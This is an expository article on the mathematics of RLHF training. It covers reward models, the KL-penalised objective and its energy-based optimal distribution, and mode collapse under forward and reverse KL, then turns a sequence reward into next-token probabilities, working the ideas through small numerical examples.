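# Sequence-Level Rewards and Token-Level Policies in Language Model Training

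## Scoring whole responses and writing one token at a time

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The user supplies a prompt, $x$, and the model produces a response, $y$, which runs up to a special end-of-sequence token.

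People mostly judge a language model's response as a whole. They might say that one summary is better than another, that a proof is right, or that a story stops making sense halfway through. Since about 2019, developers have used such judgments to train large pretrained language models, mostly under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each judgment applies to the whole response $y$, but the model only outputs probabilities for the next token, so training has to translate the judgment into changes in those probabilities.

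### The chain rule

Write $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of a response and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability of the complete response is then a product:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, which is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The product follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over responses, so writing from left to right does not by itself rule out any behaviour.

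The factorisation makes sampling efficient. A computer draws a first token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, draws a second, and continues until it draws the end-of-sequence token. The probability of generating a particular $y$ this way is exactly $\pi(y \mid x)$. The only sum needed at each step is the one that makes the next-token probabilities add up to one, and it runs over the vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the vocabulary size of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as 201,088 tokens. At that size, a response of a hundred tokens needs a hundred sums with about 20 million terms in total, which is very little work for modern hardware.

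### A fault that no single token has

Consistency, for example, is a quality of the whole text. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked a range of language models for long stories, most with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and searched the results for contradictions. In one of their examples, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, and a little later the patient's identity card reads Robert Wilson. Either name would have been fine without the other, so the checking program pulls out passages that might conflict, compares them two at a time, and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. The rates ran from 0.113 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5-Reasoning to more than 3 for the weakest systems, counting only the contradictions detected by the judge, a language model called o4-mini. Errors tended to fall in passages where the next-token probabilities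 were more spread out, but this is only a hint of an error, because many passages have spread-out probabilities for good reasons.

A toy version of the hospital case makes the later arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose a prompt asks for a short note about a patient, and everything in the note is settled except the patient's name, which appears once in the opening and once in the closing line. Each name is one token. A model opens with "Michael" with probability 0.6 and with "Robert" with probability 0.4. After "Michael" it is careless and closes with either name half the time. After "Robert" it repeats the name with probability 0.9. The chain rule gives four possible responses:

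| Opening | Closing | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | Michael | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Michael | Robert | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Robert | Robert | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 |
| Robert | Michael | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0 |

The last column is a sequence-level reward, a single number $R(x, y)$ for a complete response. Here it is 1 if the names match and 0 otherwise, and the model's average reward is 0.66.

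### Where the number comes from

In the toy case, a one-line program can compute the reward. A program can also compute it for some real tasks, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code against tests.

No such program exists for most of what people care about in text, so developers train a network, the reward model, to predict human judgments. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this with a version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent scores on an absolute scale, so they showed labellers four responses to the same input and asked for the best. These choices were still noisy. On four-way choices about sentiment and summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

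The usual way to turn noisy choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which works on pairs. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward, $p = e^R$, gives

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{R(x,y^+)}}{e^{R(x,y^+)} + e^{R(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

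where $y^+$ is the response that the labeller chose, $y^-$ is the one that the labeller rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 0 between the rewards means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over the collected pairs. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2.

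In the standard design, the reward model is a language model with one small layer added on top. This layer takes the network's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number, the score. It uses the last token because the model processes text from left to right, so only the state at that token can reflect the complete response.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the constant by rescaling their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's output. The Bradley–Terry form also ranks all responses to a prompt from worse to better, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer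 A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

### Energies, and a very long sum

There is an older way to get from scores to probabilities, which comes from physics. An energy function $E(x, y)$ gives every complete sequence a score, lower being better, and defines probabilities by

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-E(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{-E(x,y')}$$

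The sum $Z(x)$, over all possible responses, is the partition function, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Energy is minus reward, up to scale: set $E = -R/\beta$ for some positive number $\beta$, and a high reward becomes a low energy. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same difference in reward count for more. In the toy case with $\beta = 1$, $Z$ has four terms, $e + e + 1 + 1 \approx 7.44$, and each consistent note gets probability $e/7.44 \approx 0.37$. (These probabilities depend on the reward alone and ignore the model's own habits.)

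An energy function can be any function of the complete text. It can compare the last line with the first directly, and it doesn't require a score for a partial response. However, $Z$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that, with $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and responses of up to $T$ tokens, the number of terms grows as $V^T$. For 100 tokens, that is about $10^{530}$ terms with the gpt-oss vocabulary and about $10^{450}$ with Llama 2's much smaller vocabulary of 32,000. In the 2019 experiments, GPT-2 continued passages by just 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which still allows about $10^{113}$ continuations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Leaving out shorter responses barely changes these counts, because each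 extra token multiplies the number of sequences by $V$.

Changing the vocabulary size doesn't make the sum feasible to compute either, even though a larger $V$ usually means a smaller $T$. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), whose model has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, explain in *Solar Open Technical Report* that larger vocabularies generally compress text better. The same text then takes fewer tokens.

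Comparing two finished responses is easy because $Z$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, which is $e^{-E(x,y_1)+E(x,y_2)}$. The Bradley–Terry formula is an energy-based model of this kind whose partition function has only two terms. Generating a response is harder. The standard tools are Markov-chain Monte Carlo methods, which start from some sequence and change it repeatedly, using such ratios to accept or reject each change, until the sequence behaves like a random draw from the right distribution. The left-to-right model avoids two problems with these samplers that Blondel and colleagues point out: they are hard to run in parallel, and their draws are not truly independent because nobody runs them to convergence in practice.

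### What training asks for

Training does not usually start from nothing. It starts from a model that already writes well, and developers keep a fixed copy of that model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far the policy has moved. The usual objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

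averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, a charge with weight $\beta$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes each response than the reference model does. It is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The opposite case, where the policy rarely produces text that the reference model often produces, increases the divergence much less, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Like $Z$, the divergence is a sum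 over all responses, but this sum is an average under the policy, so a developer can estimate it from samples. For each sample, the chain rule turns the logarithm into a sum of one term per token.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep some randomness in the policy and to keep its output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only the style. According to Lambert, most implementations still use a KL penalty in 2026.

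The toy case shows what $\beta$ does. Take the model in the table as the reference model, and consider a policy that opens as before but always closes with the same name. Its expected reward rises from 0.66 to 1, and its divergence from the reference model is $0.6 \log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.36) \approx 0.46$, with natural logarithms. The objective is therefore 0.77 at $\beta = 0.5$, which is better than the reference model's 0.66, but 0.54 at $\beta = 1$, which is worse. Other policies score higher at both values of $\beta$, and the best policy for a given $\beta$ has an exact formula that includes a partition function.

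### One action or many

Researchers formally describe this problem in two ways. In the first, the whole response is a single action. The policy gets a prompt $x$, picks one response $y$ from all possible responses, and receives the reward $R(x,y)$, which ends the episode. This is a contextual bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, and called contextual because the prompt provides context for the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as a problem with no states to move between and an action set of every possible response.

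In the second description, each token is an action in a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model for a series of choices in which each one leads to a new state. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) define the state as the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the transition as appending the new token. The transition is deterministic, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward is zero at every step until the last, where it is $R(x,y)$ for the complete response.

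Researchers disagree about how much the two descriptions differ. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level process reduces to a bandit problem. Because transitions are deterministic and the only reward comes at the end, writing a response is equivalent to pulling one of an enormous number of arms. This is right about the objective, since a given policy earns the same expected reward under either description. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) find a contradiction in common practice, where developers treat the task as a bandit problem when fitting the reward model but then optimise the policy token by token.

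Unlike the bandit view, the token-level view assigns a value to an unfinished response. In the toy case, if the reference model finishes the note, the expected reward is 0.5 when the note opens with "Michael" and 0.9 when it opens with "Robert". The reward function doesn't provide either number because it scores only complete notes. But a policy that picks the opening name well has to reflect something like these values before the closing name is written.

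A developer with a preference over sequences can keep it in a separate scorer or train it into a policy's next-token probabilities, either by reinforcement learning against the scorer or directly from comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation. The scorer only has to evaluate finished responses, but it can't write them. The policy can write a response using one pass per token, but each of its probabilities has to account for everything that might follow. The tradeoffs of moving a preference between these forms depend on how hard it is to account for those continuations and on what happens when the policy gets this wrong.

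## The distribution that the training objective asks for

Exactly one distribution over responses maximises the training objective, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. For a single prompt $x$, left out of the notation where it isn't needed, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The reward $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, so both sums fit under one logarithm:

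$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to one. They add up to a partition function, and dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the target distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

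Substituting $Z\pi^*$ for the denominator and taking $\log Z$ out of the sum leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximiser, and its score is $\beta \log Z$. Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus, by setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Any other policy scores lower than $\pi^*$ by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$. For the hospital note, the best possible scores are 0.83 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.76 at $\beta = 1$, against 0.77 and 0.66 for the better of the two policies compared earlier.

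The target $\pi^*$ is an energy-based model with energy $-R/\beta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, point out that this form follows from the objective, whichever algorithm optimises it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to fit a token-level policy to an energy-based model of complete responses. The penalty measures the policy's divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is different from the divergence from $\pi^*$ that training as a whole reduces.

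### An example with four responses

Most of the calculations from here on use a second small example, in which the reward favours something that the reference model rarely writes. Every response has two tokens, each either a or b. The reference model starts with a with probability 0.8 and with b with probability 0.2. After a, it writes a again with probability 0.9. After b, it writes either token with probability 0.5. The response "ba" earns a reward of $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$ and the others earn nothing. With $\beta = 1$:

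| Response | Reference | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| ab | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ba | 0.10 | ln 11 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| bb | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2$, so the target scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the objective. The untrained reference model scores 0.24. A policy that always writes "ba" gets the highest possible reward but loses $\ln 10$ to the divergence penalty, so at this $\beta$ it scores 0.10, less than the untrained model.

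### What β does

For any two responses, $Z$ cancels from the ratio of their target probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

A reward lead of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$. In the example, the factor is 11 at $\beta = 1$. Halving $\beta$ squares the factor to 121 and gives "ba" 93% of the target probability. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the factor to about 3.3, so "ba" gets 27% and "aa" remains the most likely response, with 58%. The two are equally likely at $\beta \approx 1.21$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this crossing point for any pair of responses. They also show how steep the exponential is at commonly used settings. At $\beta = 0.001$, a lead of 0.1 multiplies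 the odds by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$.

Responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. In the example, "aa" is nine times as likely as "ab" at every $\beta$. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, lowering $\beta$ towards zero removes the wrong responses and scales up the probabilities of the correct ones by the same factor. Dymetman calls the limit the filtered model. For the hospital note, this model writes "Michael" twice with probability 0.45 and "Robert" twice with probability 0.55. Its divergence from the reference model is $-\log 0.66 \approx 0.42$. The consistent policy in the previous section had a higher divergence, 0.46, for the same reward because it kept the original probabilities for the opening name.

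The effect of $\beta$ on accuracy depends on how good the reference model is. Dymetman calculates the $\beta$ at which 90% of the target's responses are correct. It is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference model is right 90% of the time, $\beta$ is infinite, so the reward should have no influence. Dymetman suggests choosing the target's accuracy and then solving for $\beta$, which requires an estimate of the reference model's accuracy. Training usually applies one $\beta$ to prompts of very different difficulty, so the target's accuracy differs between prompts.

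Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target distribution, because it multiplies every unnormalised probability and $Z$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. This is useful because comparisons between responses can't determine the constant. The constant must be the same for all responses to the prompt, so a bonus that grows with length, for instance, would change the target. The scale of the reward also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving $\beta$.

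If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the target does too, however high the reward. This rarely happens, because a language model normally gives every token some probability. But a very unlikely response needs a very large reward to have appreciable probability in the target. A response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ needs a reward about $69\beta$ higher than that of a response the reference model almost always gives for the two to be equally likely in the target.

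### The reference model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. They make this reading literal for rewards that are never positive by treating $e^{R}$ as the probability that a response is acceptable. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta = 1$ the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

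The four-response example fits this description after subtracting $\ln 11$ from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged. The judge in this example always accepts "ba" and accepts any other response with probability $1/11$. The judge therefore accepts a random response from the reference model with probability $0.10 + 0.90/11 = 2/11$. An accepted response is "ba" with probability $0.10/(2/11) = 0.55$, as in the table. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ is like requiring two such judges, deciding independently, to both accept the response.

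Dividing the objective by $\beta$ gives $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is at most $\log Z$. With the shifted rewards and $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is the probability of acceptance, so training raises a lower bound on its log. Statisticians call this method variational inference. When they can't sample from a posterior, they search for an approximation to it within a family of distributions they can sample from.

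Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. At $\beta = 0$ the objective is expected reward alone, and if a single response has the highest reward, the optimal policy always produces it. They stress that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would fix this, since nobody wants a language model that can say only one thing, even if it is the best thing. When several responses tie for the highest reward, a policy that always produces one of them scores the same as a policy that uses them all, as Dymetman also points out.

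Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the divergence term leads to degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. Since the two descriptions have the same optimum, the dispute is partly about names. The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates the mistake of choosing a bad target from that of failing to reach a good one. It offers little help in choosing $\beta$, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the reference model.

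### When the policy cannot match the target

By the chain rule, some set of next-token probabilities reproduces any target distribution exactly. A particular network may be unable to compute those probabilities, in which case training can at best find the closest policy that the network can represent. Which policy is closest depends on the direction of the divergence. The objective uses the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which, like the penalty, averages over the policy's own responses. It therefore increases little when the policy leaves out some of the responses that are likely under the target. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the target's responses, so these omissions increase it most.

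Suppose the policy in the hospital note example has to pick the closing name independently of the opening one. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is almost exactly the filtered model. The policy that minimizes forward KL writes "Robert" with probability 0.55 in each place, so it keeps both names in use, but about half its notes give the patient two different names. The policy that minimizes reverse KL writes "Robert" in both places nearly every time, so its notes are consistent but almost never use "Michael".

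Dymetman ran a larger version of this test that can still be computed exactly. It has 27 three-token sequences, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. In the restricted policy, the third token depends only on the second. At $\beta = 0.2$, optimising the usual objective put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. The best forward-KL policy stayed much closer to the filtered model but produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the reference model. Dymetman emphasises how far the usual objective ends up from the filtered model. But a method that leaves 61% of responses invalid would also be a poor choice for most purposes, so neither direction of the KL divergence makes up for a policy that can't represent the target.

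Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the target exactly. It still collapsed at small $\beta$ when training started from the reference model, but much less when training started from the solution for a larger $\beta$. The path of training can therefore lose responses even when the target includes them and the policy can represent them.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, define the target as an explicit energy-based model and then fit a policy to it by minimising forward KL. This requires samples from the target, which they cannot draw directly, so they draw from a stand-in model and weight each sample by its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the stand-in. Whenever the policy being trained gets closer to the target than the stand-in is, it replaces the stand-in.

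Their framework also covers preferences about a whole collection of texts. A GPT-2 model trained on biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time, and Khalifa and colleagues set a goal of 50%. The closest distribution to the original that meets such a goal has the same exponential form as $\pi^*$. Raising the share from 7.4% to 50% multiplies the odds by about 12.5, which is equivalent to a reward of about $2.5\beta$ for each biography of a woman. Training raised the share to only about 36%.

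In 17 other experiments, each text had to meet a condition, such as containing a given word or having a positive tone. The KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues met the condition slightly more often, while the forward-KL method produced more varied text. In one of these experiments, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the KL-penalised policy were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. When training stopped, the forward-KL policies still sometimes produced text that didn't meet the condition.

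Later work treats the direction as adjustable. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) compared several divergences and found that none was best everywhere, though the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise, often beat forward KL by a wide margin. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. They kept the filtered model as the target and varied the divergence between forward and reverse KL. The policy was more likely to find a proof in one attempt near the reverse end, but it solved more problems in 256 attempts near the forward end, where it also outperformed every other training method they tested.

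But forward KL doesn't always preserve more than reverse KL. Lambert describes a case where fitting a model to new examples with forward KL takes probability away from things the model could already do, while reverse KL shifts one part of the distribution and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Whether the objective is built to lose modes

In this literature, a mode is a distinct cluster of likely responses, such as one way of solving a problem. Lost modes are usually explained by the fact that reverse KL penalizes omissions only weakly. GX-Chen and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the target itself is the earlier cause. A flexible enough policy can match the target under either direction of KL, they say, so it matters more whether the target is diverse. At the small values of $\beta$ in common use, slight differences in reward concentrate nearly all of the target's probability on the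 highest-scoring responses. When a common and an unusual correct answer have equal rewards, the unusual one stays as rare relative to the common one as it was before training, at any $\beta$.

They also show that changing the penalty to forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, creates a new target, $\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is different from fitting the original target by forward KL. In the four-response example, the new target gives "ba" a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.55. It still makes "aa" nine times as likely as "ab", although the two answers are equally good.

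The mathematics is right, but "collapse" can mean either failing to add diversity or losing diversity that the reference model had. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, a target that keeps the reference model's 15 to 1 ratio between two correct answers has failed, although training to it would neither add nor remove diversity among correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues therefore reach the opposite conclusion for right-or-wrong rewards, that the target is sound and the loss of diversity comes from the divergence used to approach it. The objection to the target is strongest when rewards are continuous, because a reward model rarely gives two good responses exactly the same score, and a small $\beta$ magnifies differences that may be only noise.

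GX-Chen and colleagues' own test suggests that the target distribution isn't the only cause of collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a 1 or a 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either. Under the ordinary KL-penalised objective, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer, in most cases 1, which the original model already favoured. The target keeps the original odds between the two answers, so it can't explain any run that settled on 2, and it can explain the runs that settled on 1 only if those odds were extreme.

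*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar evidence. Its experiment uses a small set of actions, several of them correct and equally rewarded, and computes the objective exactly, which rules out sampling noise. At a small $\beta$, the reverse-KL target would almost always choose a correct action and would keep the reference model's proportions among the correct ones. Yet across a range of penalty weights, policies trained with the standard penalties either lost accuracy or drifted further from those proportions than a policy trained with a penalty designed to protect them. *ARMOR* (2026) reports another sign of dropped modes in language models. As $\beta$ rose, the policy's reverse KL from the reference model shrank quickly and its forward KL much more slowly. A policy that followed the target for a right-or-wrong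 reward would show the opposite pattern. In the hospital note example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the target's forward KL from 2.98 to 0.33, but its reverse KL only from 0.42 to 0.22.

The KL penalty is not the cause of the collapse either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL term as counteracting it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. In the Lean experiments, the policies that lost the most coverage were trained with $\beta = 0$, so they provide little evidence about the KL-regularised target. A strong penalty, with $\beta = 0.1$, helped to prevent the loss. The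 penalty does not rule out collapse, however. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does because every response keeps a non-zero probability, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never be sampled in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. They pick a threshold for a good response and an anchor $z$, the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. Every response $y$ above the threshold gets the reward $R(z) + \beta \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The added term cancels the reference probability, so the target gives all good responses the same probability. With this reward, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, responses scored better on a separate reward model and fell into more distinct kinds, although a measure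 of semantic diversity barely changed.

The number task is too simple to expose a weakness in the method. A checker that looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem accepts a correct answer no matter how much rambling precedes it, and there are far more rambling solutions than clear ones. A target that gives all accepted solutions equal probability would therefore consist almost entirely of rambling. The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps such text rare in the ordinary target.

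## Turning a sequence reward into next-token probabilities

In the four-response example, the target gives "ba" a probability of 0.55. A policy generates "ba" one token at a time, starting with b, which receives no reward on its own. To match the target, the policy must start with b three times as often as the reference model does, because of a reward that depends on the next token. The chain rule determines the size of this increase.

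### Splitting the target into steps

Write $s$ for a context, meaning the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $\pi(s)$ for the probability that a response begins with those tokens. The target probability of a context is the sum over all responses that begin with it:

$$\pi^*(s) = \sum_{y \text{ begins with } s} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}{Z(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

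The expectation runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Taking its logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ puts it back on the scale of rewards, and the result is the soft value of the context:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta} \mid s\big]$$

A finished response leaves nothing to average over, so its soft value is its reward. (A bare $V$, without a context in brackets, is still the vocabulary size.) The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer context divided by that of the shorter one, and $Z(x)$ cancels:

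$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(s, y_t) - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $(s, y_t)$ is the context with $y_t$ appended. The target makes a token more likely than the reference model does exactly when appending the token raises the soft value. When we multiply the next-token probabilities along a response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving $R(x,y) - V(x)$ in the exponent. Since $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$, the product is exactly the target distribution.

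The next-token probabilities must add up to one, which gives a rule for computing soft values backwards from the end of the response:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{y_t} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s)\, e^{V(s, y_t)/\beta}$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, usually through an average or a maximum. The soft version averages the exponentials of those values and then takes the logarithm. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present it as a classical result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Blondel and colleagues show that for text it also follows from the chain rule of probability alone. They sum out the last token, divide to get its conditional probability, and repeat for the token before it.

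In the example, with $\beta = 1$, $e^{V}$ is 11 for "ba" and 1 for the other finished responses. After the first token, $e^{V}$ is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 1 = 6$ if that token is "b" and 1 if it is "a". At the prompt, it is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 6 = 2$, which is $Z$. The target therefore starts with "b" with probability $0.2 \times 6/2 = 0.6$, and then continues with "a" with probability $0.5 \times 11/6 \approx 0.917$. Multiplying these gives "ba" a probability of 0.55.

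The judge from the Bayesian reading gives the same answer. It accepts 2/11 of the reference model's responses overall and 6/11 of those that open with b. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted responses that open with b is $0.2 \times (6/11)/(2/11) = 0.6$.

### What a soft value measures

$V(s)$ is defined by averaging over the reference model's continuations, but it is also the highest score any policy can get from $s$ onwards, where the score is the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence of the remaining tokens. After b, that score is $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, which is between the average reward when the reference model finishes the response (1.20) and the highest possible reward (2.40).

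The soft value always lies between the average and the maximum, and $\beta$ determines where. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the two limits, which are the average when $\beta$ is very large and the maximum when $\beta$ approaches zero. After b, the soft value is 1.27 at $\beta = 10$, little more than the average, because the heavy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. It rises to 2.33 at $\beta = 0.1$, where the penalty is light enough that the policy can almost always choose a next.

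*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the soft value differs from the average by exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reference model's continuations from the target's. In the example, this gap is 0.59 after b and zero after a, where every continuation earns the same reward. The average is therefore least accurate in contexts where the policy will later behave very differently from the reference model.

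### Two policies that use less information

The easiest way to use a reward that depends on the last token is to change only that token's probabilities. After "b", the resulting policy generates "a" with probability 0.917, which matches the target. But it still generates "b" first only 20% of the time, so the probability of "ba" is 0.183.

A better shortcut looks ahead but uses average values. It replaces each soft value in the next-token formula with the average reward under the reference model and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. After b, the average is half of $\ln 11$, and its exponential is 3.32 instead of 6. This policy opens with b 45% of the time. All the policies below use $\beta = 1$:

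| Policy | Opens with b | Writes "ba" | Expected reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Changes the last token only | 0.200 | 0.183 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.358 |
| Uses average values | 0.453 | 0.416 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.649 |
| Uses soft values | 0.600 | 0.550 | 1.32 | 0.63 | 0.693 |

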